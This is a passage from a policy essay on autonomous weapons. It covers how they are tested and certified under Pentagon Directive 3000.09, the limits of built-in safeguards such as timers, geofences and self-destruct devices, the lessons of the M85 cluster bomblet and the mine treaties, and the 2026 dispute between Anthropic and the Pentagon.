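Unlike fog, an enemy looks for a weapon's weak points. A mistake that occurs once in 10,000 random trials may occur every time after the enemy learns what triggers it. Directive 3000.09 therefore requires weapons to work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An army can hire a team to play the enemy, which is one of the best ways to find faults. But if the team finds none in a month, testers can't calculate a failure rate from that result, because a determined attacker's attempts are not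 a random sample.

Earlier test results may also no longer apply after a software update. Engineers can show that some changes, such as a new map display, do not affect targeting. But retraining a neural network changes numbers throughout it, so correcting an error in snow may introduce one in sunshine. An army that retrained its weapons every week and wanted to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for each version would need more than 4,000 failure-free trials a day.

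The directive requires testers to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram an AI system with new data to correct unwanted behaviour. It also requires new tests after changes, to check that critical safety features still work. Both requirements are sensible, but they conflict in practice, because an army has less evidence about the version it is using when it corrects its software faster.

New Pentagon rules from September 2026 require developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified, and require a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions (MeriTalk, *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). Following these rules should catch some programming errors. They are less useful for a trained recognition model, because reading its code usually doesn't reveal its mistakes.

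### What simulation can and cannot add

Simulation can help address the shortage of live trials. A computer can run a million simulated attacks in the time it takes to arrange a few live ones. It can also include scenes that testers could never stage, such as children running towards a vehicle as a missile arrives. Testers can change one detail at a time to see which changes make the software go wrong.

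Cummings describes researchers who used a 3D simulator to show a recognition program a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in unusual positions, such as on their sides. The program misidentified them. She notes that vehicles often end up in such positions on a battlefield. Current models probably do better than this software, which dates from 2019 or earlier, but simulation remains a cheap way to find a fault before anyone fires a weapon.

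It is much harder to use a simulator to show that faults are absent. Suppose a million simulated attacks produce no errors, and the army also runs 300 live trials that all come out as the simulator predicted. The simulated attacks show that the software almost never fails inside the simulator, but the live trials show only that the simulator and reality disagree in fewer than about 1% of cases. Together they support a failure rate below about 1%, which the live trials would have supported by themselves.

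Defenders of simulation can reply that they trust a simulator both because its results match real trials and because it rests on physics, which describes very well how a missile flies or how radar reflects from metal. That is a good reason to trust simulated tests of steering. But nobody has an equally good theory of how frightened civilians behave or what an enemy will invent, and the people who build the simulator may overlook the same situations as the people who built the weapon.

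### Cummings's case for certification

Cummings proposes replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", which Heller also supports. She considers the first phrase too vague to guide designers, because it could mean that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or that a person watches it until impact and can call it off. Even an attentive person takes about half a second to notice a problem and react, and stress and time pressure make mistakes more likely.

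In 1994, two American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation found that 130 human errors contributed to the accident.

Cummings proposes that people certify both the target and the weapon. A senior decision-maker would certify that the target is legitimate and set the conditions for attacking it. The manufacturer and the armed forces would have to prove, through rigorous tests, that the weapon identifies such targets and follows the rules of engagement better than people would in similar circumstances. They would also have to meet international standards, which do not exist yet, and protect the weapon against hacking. Cummings would also end American manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

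She thinks a Tomahawk fired at a fixed, well-mapped building already meets the standard. Weapons that use machine learning to find moving targets did not meet it in 2019, and she did not expect that to change soon.

The proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on the people who build and buy the weapon. Ending manufacturers' legal protection would also give them a financial reason to look for faults. But showing that a weapon beats a human benchmark takes more trials than a test that relies on a clean record. Suppose people attack wrongly in 2% of cases and a weapon does so in 1%. Testers would need roughly 1,800 representative trials of each to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference.

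Cummings concedes that engineers do not know how to test such systems for possible errors, or how to predict when a recognition program will misidentify something. Until they do, her standard would exclude many of the weapons that campaigners want to ban. She and the campaigners disagree mainly about what should happen if testing improves.

Civil aviation offers some hope of showing that an autonomous weapon is safe enough, but its methods depend on understanding how parts fail. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be so rare that one would be unlikely in a billion hours of flight. Test flights alone can't confirm such a low rate, so engineers analyse how each part can fail, add backups and calculate the combined risk. They can do the same for much of a drone, including its engine and steering, but they don't understand as well why a neural network mistakes one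 object for another.

Another of Cummings's examples raises a problem for her argument about certification. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse about 500 yards away. The guided bomb worked properly, so it would have deserved certification. The error was in the choice of target, which officials had reviewed and approved.

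Cummings accepts that people will make such mistakes when they certify targets, but argues that responsibility for them is at least clear. That helps investigators afterwards, but saving the journalists would have required somebody to notice the error before impact. She mentions weapons with cameras that let a pilot redirect them in the last moments, and considers the task too rushed to count as meaningful control. Even so, a military can certify a weapon and still keep that last chance to stop a mistake. A target's certification also goes out of date, since a warehouse that officials approve as a target on Monday may shelter families by Thursday.

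### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's directive, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is a working example of certification. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no formal or agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the circumstances. For example, a crew facing incoming missiles has less time to think than staff planning a strike on a bridge.

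That is a fair reason for flexibility, but testers can't check whether an operator's judgement reaches the appropriate level until someone has decided what that level is. They can still check whether the operator understands the display or manages to stop an attack within four seconds.

The testing duties are more concrete. They apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons alike:

- Testers must use realistic conditions, including enemy action, and look for unexpected behaviour.
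- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator.
- Operators must have a clear display and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- After fielding, the armed forces must watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests.

Senior officials must also review some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The department's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Before development, they must confirm that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they must confirm that the tests were realistic and that engineers can correct the software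 quickly. A weapon needs a new review if a change to its algorithms, targets, mission or surroundings takes it well outside what the officials approved.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review, though not from testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that strike only objects;
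- supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again striking only objects;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming them.

The exemption for supervised defences is understandable, because navies and armies have long experience with them. But the objects they target may have people inside, as when Patriot batteries shot down crewed aircraft in 2003.

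The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use them, and those intentions can change faster than hardware. Anduril, an American manufacturer, makes Altius drones that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack. Tests of that arrangement measure how the drone and the operator perform together. If commanders removed the operator, they would be using the drone in a way that nobody had tested. The directive forbids commanders to do this without approval.

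The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. It also does not bind the CIA, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, although the agency has been active in using armed drones.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The weapon must still be tested, but senior officials no longer check whether the tests were good enough. The pressure to use the waiver could be strong. Wallach notes that Robert Gates, as defence secretary, authorised new drones for Iraq and Afghanistan before testers had finished with them. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration, according to a summary by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

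It is hard to tell how strict the review is. Breaking Defense reported that, as of 2019, the Pentagon said no weapon had yet needed to go through it. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews under the revised directive, the department did not comment. The lack of reviews up to 2019 may mean that the requirement discouraged bad proposals or that it was easy to avoid, and outsiders have no figures to show which.

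### What has changed since 2025

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. The 90 days ended in early September, and no new version was publicly known by early December, although the Pentagon may have completed one without announcing it. The 2023 text therefore remains the best guide to the rules.

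A Pentagon official describes those rules as stricter than they are, claiming in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive also covers weapons that need no operator once activated, and sets out how to get them approved. A targeting doctrine from April 2026 goes further and suggests that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

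The offices that check weapons have lost capacity. In 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees realistic testing independently of the developers, to cut about half the office's staff. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

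The division in charge of the Pentagon's "responsible AI" policy had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) takes this figure from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO also found that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April.

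The same auditors questioned officials from ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, leaving this undecided is a problem, because monitoring is how an army finds out that its test results no longer apply.

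Hegseth has also told officials to approve weapons that defend against drones faster. In a memo of 28 September 2026, he asks lawyers to finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. He also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials must give interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and commanders must weigh the danger of waiting. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November.

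There is a reasonable case for the memo, because drones kill people while officials process paperwork, and repeating an identical safety review wastes time. Whether it works depends on what officials treat as the same use. A gun that shoots down drones over a desert base may be safe there but dangerous beside a town, where its missed shots land among houses.

Procurement is speeding up. Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027, and National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes plans for a buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. Early trials with soldiers can improve weapons, because soldiers find problems that engineers miss. But a Senate proposal would give a similar command its own budget and authority over operational tests, so an organisation whose purpose is to get autonomous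 weapons into use would also help decide whether they were ready.

The same Senate bill, which the Armed Services Committee finished drafting in June, would put more of the safeguards into law. It would require the existing senior review, set testing criteria, and create a record of failures and near misses. It would also tie "appropriate levels of human judgment" to features that testers could check, such as an operator's ability to stop an attack, a fail-safe for returning to manual control, and a log of how the system chose its targets. Liang reports that the House committee's version was sparser and left more to the Pentagon.

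### Who decides what is "safe enough"?

An army can use statistics to check whether a weapon's failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but not to decide whether that rate is acceptable. The directive requires the Pentagon to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting its military objectives, but gives no number. It has the research chief oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". So the department that wants the weapon also sets the threshold, and the civilians who would bear much of the risk have no say in it.

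The harm also depends on the number of attacks, so an official who approves a weapon based on its error rate alone has not decided how many people the army may kill by mistake. If 1 in 1,000 attacks is wrongful, 200,000 cheap drones that each attack once would make about 200 wrongful attacks.

A single reliability figure can also hide the difference between missing a target and hitting a school bus. Testers could set a separate limit for attacks on protected people and publish that limit even if they kept the results secret.

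Suppliers may have their own view of what is safe. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that vendors must let the military use their AI models for "any lawful use". Anthropic, an American AI company, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and Liang describes the Pentagon's response as unprecedented coercion. A manufacturer often knows its software's weaknesses better than the buyer does. So although there are good arguments against letting a company decide how an elected government fights, a rule that overrides a manufacturer's objections should at least require somebody to examine them.

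### Could another state check a certificate?

A certificate would reassure other governments more if they could check it, but software is difficult to check from outside. Inspectors can count missile launchers, whereas a drone that chooses its own targets may look exactly like one whose operator approves each strike. To tell them apart, inspectors would need to see the software, which would also show them how to fool it.

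If a state did let inspectors study one version of the software, they could later use a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, to check whether a particular drone carried that version. They would need access to the drone and a way of reading its memory that the owner could not fake. Even then, the owner could load different software an hour after they left. A matching fingerprint also shows only that two copies are the same, not that either is safe.

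Inspectors could instead test the weapon without seeing its code. They would choose the scenarios, the owner would run the trials, and both would watch the results. Such tests could reveal a good deal, but the owner might submit a more cautious version than the one it fields, and the inspectors would learn a weakness from every failure. Close allies might accept that risk, but enemies probably would not, even though they have the most reason to distrust each other's certificates.

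Investigators can sometimes examine a weapon after an attack. In Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian specialists could read the recognition code because the Russians had not encrypted it, but an army that wanted to hide its software could easily encrypt it.

Wallach's objection to the original directive was that nothing ensures other countries will adopt American standards. Every army still has selfish reasons to test, since a weapon that attacks the wrong target may attack the army's own troops. That motive is much weaker when the people at risk are foreign civilians.

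Governments could compare their procedures more easily than their software. They could publish their testing standards, the number of weapons they have reviewed and the number they have rejected, without revealing how the weapons work. The United States already publishes its directive. NSPM-11 also requires officials to prepare standard methods for testing national security AI, and the government may publish those methods where it considers that appropriate. If it does, other states could copy the methods or point out their flaws, though they would still have to take the results on trust.

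## Can time limits, boundaries and self-destruct devices stand in for human control?

An army that can't prove its weapon rarely makes mistakes can still limit where and for how long the weapon operates. A timer can stop a truck-hunting weapon after an hour, whether its recognition software is good or bad. The main attraction of built-in limits is that they can contain the damage even when engineers have overestimated the software. How much they protect civilians depends on who sets them and what that person knows about the place.

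### What each limit does and how it fails

- *Target types.* The weapon may attack only things that match certain profiles, such as the signal of one kind of radar. This rules out whole classes of mistake, since a weapon that homes in on radar signals is unlikely to attack a bus. It fails when civilian objects share the profile.
- *Area.* The weapon compares its position with a boundary in its memory and holds fire outside it. This fails if the weapon has the wrong position. An enemy can broadcast false satellite-navigation signals, a trick known as spoofing, and a drone that calculates its position 3 km too far west will search the wrong valley. Blast and fragments can also cross the boundary.
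- *Duration.* The weapon stops attacking after a set time. Clocks are cheap, accurate and very hard to jam, so this is probably the most dependable limit. But civilians can still arrive before the time runs out.
- *Number of engagements.* A cap on strikes limits the damage one faulty weapon can do. A loitering munition that explodes on impact has a cap of one by design. If an army launches 1,000 of them, however, the operation as a whole has a cap of 1,000.
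- *Fixed mission parameters.* The software can't change its own targets, area or time limit during the mission. This protects the other limits from a program that goes on learning after launch, which the ICRC fears could apply force in ways its user never foresaw. It also keeps a mistaken setting in place, and a hacker may be able to get around it.
- *Remote deactivation.* An operator sends a command that stops the weapon. This requires a working link, an operator who has noticed the problem, and enough time.
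- *Self-destruction and self-neutralisation.* A self-destruct mechanism blows the weapon up, usually after a set time. A self-neutralisation mechanism makes it inoperable without destroying it. Both are meant to keep the weapon from remaining a danger after its mission, but either can fail. A self-destructing warhead can also injure people nearby, while a neutralised one still contains explosive.

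Remote deactivation is the only one of these measures that lets a person make a new decision after launch. The others carry out or protect decisions already made, so it matters who made them. A commander who sets the timer for a particular road exercises control, whereas a factory setting applies the decision of an engineer who knew nothing about that road.

A 2020 report by the ICRC and SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, treats limits on the weapon as one of three types of control. The other two are control over the surroundings, such as keeping civilians out, and human supervision. As Grounded Curiosity explains, the report calls for combining them.

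### When the radio link is lost

Engineers can design a stop command in two ways. The weapon can keep attacking unless it receives an order to stop, or it can attack only while it keeps receiving a permission signal. The designs differ most when the communications link fails, because only the first would keep attacking.

Suppose both weapons have a one-hour timer, and the enemy starts jamming their radio links after ten minutes. The weapon that needs permission to keep attacking stops within seconds, but the one that waits for an order to stop can go on attacking for the remaining 50 minutes because nobody can call it off.

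The second design is much safer for civilians, but it lets the enemy disable the weapon with a jammer, so many armies will prefer the first. They could compromise by letting the weapon continue for five minutes after it loses contact. Someone would then have to judge whether the last information received from the area is likely to stay true for five minutes, which is harder beside a busy road than on the open sea.

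If people can't intervene, the ICRC wants the weapon to have an effective self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism, plus a backup that deactivates it. The UN draft of December 2025 would accept either timely deactivation or a device such as a self-destruct mechanism. These two options protect people from different dangers. If a school bus that resembles a target enters the area in the fortieth minute of an hour-long mission, an operator with a working link can call off the attack, but a mechanism that destroys the weapon at the end of the hour would act too late to protect the bus.

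### How many civilian trucks are inside the circle?

Area limits can seem more protective than they are because they are easy to state in numbers. Suppose there are, on average, 0.2 civilian trucks per square kilometre that match the weapon's target profile. A search circle with a radius of 2 km covers about 12.6 square kilometres and contains about 2.5 of these trucks on average. Reducing the radius to 1 km reduces the area to about 3.1 square kilometres and the average to about 0.6 trucks.

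Halving the radius therefore excludes three-quarters of the trucks. But if they are scattered at random, the smaller circle still has a 47% chance of containing at least one, compared with 92% for the larger circle. To bring the chance below 5%, the commander would have to shrink the radius to under 300 metres, which leaves the weapon very little area to search.

A cap of one strike would limit the harm, but the weapon might still hit the wrong truck. Suppose the circle also contains one army truck, and the weapon, unable to tell the trucks apart, attacks one at random. It has a 63% chance of hitting a civilian truck in the larger circle and a 26% chance in the smaller one.

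These figures describe a single moment, while a real search takes time and trucks move. If *d* is the number of matching trucks per square kilometre, *r* the radius of the circle, *v* their speed and *t* the length of the search, the average number that are inside the circle at some point is:

*N* = *d*(π*r*² + 2*rvt*)

The first term counts the trucks that are there at the start, and the second counts those that drive in later. At a speed of 10 km/h, the results are:

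| Radius | At one moment | During 10 minutes | During one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 2.5 | 3.8 | 10.5 |
| 1 km | 0.6 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 km | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

In an hour-long search, halving the radius cuts the number of trucks by only a little more than half, because most of them drive in after the search begins. So an army gains most by restricting both area and time.

All this assumes that the trucks are spread evenly, travel in straight lines at the same speed and move independently of one another. It also assumes that 0.2 is the right number. Suppose that figure comes from a survey that found 20 such trucks in a district of 100 square kilometres. On market day, 15 of them may be parked in one village. A 1 km circle around the village would then contain at least 15 trucks, while the same circle in the hills might contain none. The average will also be useless if the district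 is evacuated along one road.

The weapon will enforce the boundary equally well in the village, in the hills and on the evacuation route. To protect the truck drivers, somebody has to know about the market and the evacuation, and move the boundary or cancel the attack. If that information is a day old, even a perfectly enforced boundary may enclose people who should not be attacked.

The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against military vehicles if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. A 47% chance of a civilian vehicle being in the circle would be hard to defend under that test. The ICRC also considers an attack indiscriminate if the user doesn't know what else could trigger the weapon. It therefore wants states to allow autonomous weapons only where civilians and civilian objects are absent.

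Limits work best in places like a stretch of sea that contains only enemy warships. They keep what the commander knew at launch from going out of date, so they don't help much if the commander knew little then.

### Mines that switch themselves off

States have tried this kind of fix before on mines, which also go off without anyone choosing the particular victim. The ICRC recounts that in 1907 states agreed rules requiring certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them.

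The most detailed standard for landmines is in the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II to the CCW. It sets two requirements for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance:

- No more than 10% of the activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

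Self-deactivation here means that an essential component, such as a battery, permanently runs out. If an army scatters 10,000 mines that only just meet the standard, 1,000 will fail to destroy themselves in the first month, and ten will still be able to kill after four months. If the two mechanisms fail independently, self-deactivation has to work in 99% of the mines that didn't blow up, because 10% × 1% = 0.1%.

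One strength of the backup is that the mine needs its battery to explode, so it becomes inert when the battery dies. But it still contains explosive, and a farmer who finds it can't tell whether the battery is dead.

Under the protocol, armies that lay anti-personnel mines by hand must generally either use mines that meet the same technical standard or keep other mines inside a marked, fenced area that soldiers monitor and clear before leaving. The protocol therefore allows a device to substitute for people keeping watch. An army that uses self-destructing mines must still take feasible precautions and, where circumstances permit, warn civilians, but it does not have to fence or guard the area.

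Most states soon decided that this technical standard wasn't good enough. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 prohibits all anti-personnel mines, including those that self-destruct. The standard limited how long a mine stayed dangerous, but not whom it could kill during that time. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* makes the same objection to newer American mines, pointing out that an active mine can't distinguish a soldier from a child, even if it will destroy itself in a few days.

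The ban doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines. Amended Protocol II, which has 106 parties according to the United Nations, also remains in force. It binds the United States, Russia and China, none of which joined the ban.

### The bomblet that did well in tests

Cluster munitions are the best evidence that a self-destruct device can perform worse in war than in trials. They are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter smaller explosives, often called bomblets. Some bomblets fail to explode and lie on the ground until somebody disturbs them. In the 2000s several governments argued that a new treaty should ban only cluster munitions that lacked self-destruct mechanisms or had a failure rate above a limit such as 1%.

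Their leading example was the M85, an Israeli bomblet reputed to be the most reliable available. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) compared the bomblet's test results with what deminers found in Lebanon after Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah. King is a former British Army bomb disposal officer, Dullum worked for Norway's defence research institute, and Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines.

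An M85 shell carries 49 bomblets. The shell's spin arms them as they fall, and each should explode when it hits the ground. If the impact fuze fails, a delay mechanism should destroy the bomblet shortly afterwards.

| Source of the figure | M85 bomblets that failed to explode |
|---|---|
| Assumption of British commanders, Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% |
| Norwegian tests, 2006, average | 1.11% |
| Norwegian tests, 2006, strongest propellant charge | 1.47% |
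| Lebanon, first site | at least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, second site | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, third site | 12.2% |

At the Lebanese rates, each shell left about five unexploded bomblets instead of one for every two shells.

Three sites are a small sample, and the researchers could study only places where somebody had already reported unexploded bomblets. This exaggerates the failure rate, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. If the true rate were 1%, about 39% of shells would leave at least one unexploded bomblet, and a study of those shells alone would find a rate of about 2.6%, well short of 10%. The researchers also left out shells that had failed to open properly, so their figures are lower than a count of all unexploded bomblets would give.

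The tests hardly tested the self-destruct mechanism. The Norwegians fired 9,408 bomblets at hard ground, where the impact fuze nearly always worked. Only 35 bomblets depended on the self-destruct backup, which destroyed 26 of them and failed on nine. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%. Many more bomblets would have depended on the backup in soft ground or thick vegetation, and nobody had properly measured its reliability.

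Another weakness is that the mechanism worked only on bomblets that had armed. In the tests, 95 of the 104 unexploded bomblets had not armed. Some bomblets recovered in Lebanon had been damaged as they left the shell or collided in the air. The damage stopped them from arming, which disabled both the main fuze and the backup.

Autonomous weapons can have the same flaw. If a drone's timer runs on the computer that also selects targets, one software crash could disable both. Engineers can reduce the risk by giving the timer its own clock and power supply, and a switch that physically disconnects the warhead. They would then have to test that switch after the main software has failed, because a trial made up of successful strikes would not cover that case.

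Manufacturers and governments also disputed which failures should count. Some excluded unarmed bomblets as "non-hazardous", which reduced the M85's published failure rate to as little as 0.06%. Norwegian researchers then put unarmed bomblets in a cement mixer to imitate rough handling. Norwegian People's Aid's *Dangerous dud rate* reports that 24% of them exploded overall, and 19.4% of the M85s did.

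The M85 still failed less often than the bomblets it replaced. Norwegian People's Aid estimates in *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine* that at least 20% of the older American M42 and M46 bomblets, which have no self-destruct mechanism, fail. The mechanism may explain part of the difference, but King and colleagues caution that age, storage and manufacturing quality could also explain it.

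A safer weapon can also make its users less careful. British forces fired more than 100,000 M85 bomblets in Iraq in 2003, mostly around Basra. Human Rights Watch, which King and colleagues cite, concluded that the promise of a low failure rate had "lulled" the British into taking less care. If so, less careful use cancelled some of the protection that the self-destruct device gave civilians.

### What the cluster munitions treaty accepted

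The states that met in Dublin in May 2008 rejected an exemption based on self-destruct mechanisms or a failure rate alone. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) prohibits cluster munitions in general, but Article 2(2)(c) excludes a weapon from the definition if it has all of these characteristics:

- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
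- Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The article says these conditions are meant to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the risks from unexploded submunitions. A shell with 49 M85 bomblets fails the conditions on the number and weight of its bomblets alone.

The negotiators therefore accepted technical safeguards as part of a package. The limit on the number of submunitions also reduces the harm if the other devices fail. If 10% of submunitions fail, a weapon carrying nine leaves about one on the ground, while a rocket carrying 644 leaves about 64.

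The exclusion makes the treaty an awkward precedent against autonomy, because submunitions that search for a vehicle and attack it are autonomous under the ICRC's definition, which covers sensor-fused munitions. The treaty makes the ability to find a single target a condition of the exclusion because this ability reduces the number of explosives that an army scatters over an area. It does not declare every use of such weapons lawful, and the general rules of IHL still apply to them.

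Some governments later tried to negotiate a less strict protocol within the CCW. The draft would have exempted munitions that met the requirements in a technical annex, but the parties never adopted it.

### The return of the technical argument

Defenders of self-destructing weapons say critics base their case on old failures and underestimate the danger of fighting without these weapons. The defenders' argument has gained support since 2024, largely because of Russia's war in Ukraine.

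American policy on mines has changed with almost every president. In 2020 the Trump administration cancelled Barack Obama's restrictions, and the White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary* described the permitted mines as "non-persistent" and designed to reduce harm to civilians. Joe Biden restored most of the restrictions in 2022, but in November 2024 he approved anti-personnel mines for Ukraine (Mutalov, 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). A State Department spokesman said that unexploded mines would become inert within two weeks (The Moscow Times, 2024).

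Pete Hegseth reversed Biden's landmine policy in a memo of 2 December 2025. The memo called for a new policy within 90 days and aimed to lift geographic limits, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* adds that regional commanders may decide when and where to use non-persistent mines. The Pentagon argues that mines pose no long-term hazard if they reliably destroy or deactivate themselves.

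The Department of Defense said in answers about its 2020 policy that an American mine had a 6 in 1 million chance of remaining active after its set period. That is more than 150 times better than Amended Protocol II requires. Testing alone could support this figure only if about 500,000 mines worked without a single failure. Engineers might instead estimate it by multiplying the failure rates of the two mechanisms, but this is valid only if nothing can disable both at once, as damage did in the M85. The Stimson Center says that the United States last produced these mines in 1997 and that their failure rates are now often unknown.

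The American claim about leftover mines is plausible, because a dead battery disables the mine. But the claim doesn't address the objection about the days when the mine is active and working as intended.

Several European states now see the bans as a danger. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided in 2025 to leave the Mine Ban Convention. Ukraine has said it is suspending its participation, although Arms Control Today notes that the treaty doesn't provide for suspension or allow a country at war to withdraw.

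In September 2024, Lithuania gave notice that it was leaving the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It claimed that the technology had improved significantly since 2008 and that newer safety and self-destruct mechanisms minimised the humanitarian concerns. In response, the researchers' former partners republished the M85 study. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) states that no cluster munition on the market or in development meaningfully changes the study's conclusions, and that even a 1% failure rate would have left roughly 40,000 unexploded bomblets in Lebanon in 2006.

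Norwegian People's Aid campaigns against these weapons, so its judgement isn't neutral, but it has cleared them in more than 20 countries. The makers of a better self-destruct mechanism could settle the question with independent evidence from combat. Lithuania's strongest argument for keeping the weapons is that a small country that fears invasion may accept a lasting danger on its own soil if it thinks the alternative is occupation. This is a serious argument, but it is about what defending the country is worth, so a better self-destruct mechanism doesn't make it stronger or weaker.

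### How far does the comparison hold?

Mines and bomblets do much of their harm after the fighting has moved on, and their self-destruct mechanisms were mainly meant to prevent that. Most autonomous drones don't present the same problem. A loitering munition runs out of fuel or battery power within hours, so it can't keep searching for targets for years, although its warhead may remain dangerous where it lands. A drone also has room for better electronics than a bomblet that weighs about 300 grams and leaves its shell spinning at high speed, so the M85's 10% failure rate is a poor estimate of how often a drone's timer would fail.

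The comparison is closer for weapons that wait for a target. A drone that lands beside a road and attacks the next truck is much like an anti-vehicle mine with a camera. For such weapons, the ICRC demands a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism with a backup, which closely follows Amended Protocol II's rule on scattered anti-vehicle mines. The protocol's rule applies only "to the extent feasible", a loophole that the ICRC's version leaves out.

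The M85 also illustrates a more general problem with testing safety devices. Ordinary trials rarely exercise a device meant for emergencies, and the emergency itself may disable it. Jamming, for example, may prevent a drone from fixing its position just when its operator can no longer stop it. Its area limit and remote deactivation would then fail together, leaving only the timer.

The precedents don't support a simple rule against technical fixes. States banned mines that target people but not those that target vehicles. They exempted some target-seeking submunitions from another ban, but did not exempt thousands of small bomblets merely because each had a self-destruct mechanism. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people follows a similar pattern.

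Mines are the better guide to what happens while a weapon is active. A mine built to destroy itself on the thirtieth day can meet its technical standard even if a child steps on it on the second. Similarly, an autonomous weapon can stop on time and still attack a family's truck in the first ten minutes, unless somebody knew the family might be there.

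## Would a weapon that never erred still need human control?

Even if engineers solved every problem with sensors, testing and timers, and built an autonomous weapon that never made an unlawful attack, many opponents would still want a person to control it. They complain that technical fixes make a machine better at killing the right people without showing that anyone should leave the killing to a machine. Other critics object only to the errors, and would have no objection to a weapon that made none.

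The two groups often use the same words, but you can easily tell them apart by asking what would change their minds. Software that could tell a farmer from a fighter would answer the objection that it can't, but no improvement in software would answer the objection that no machine should decide who dies. That doesn't make the second objection better. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) points out that evidence could prove his prediction about machines wrong, and complains that nothing could do the same for his critics' faith in people.

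### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 shows how easily an objection that better technology would remove can be mistaken for a permanent one. Anthropic rejected the demand for "any lawful use" of its models and insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February its chief executive said the company could not "in good conscience" give way, a phrase Fortune used in its headline, *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). A reader might conclude that Anthropic thinks it wrong to let machines choose whom to kill.

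In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) calls partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. He adds that even fully autonomous weapons, which take people out of the loop entirely, "may prove critical for our national defense". He objects to them now because today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and using them would put American troops and civilians at risk. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, which suggests that he does not think such weapons are wrong in principle.

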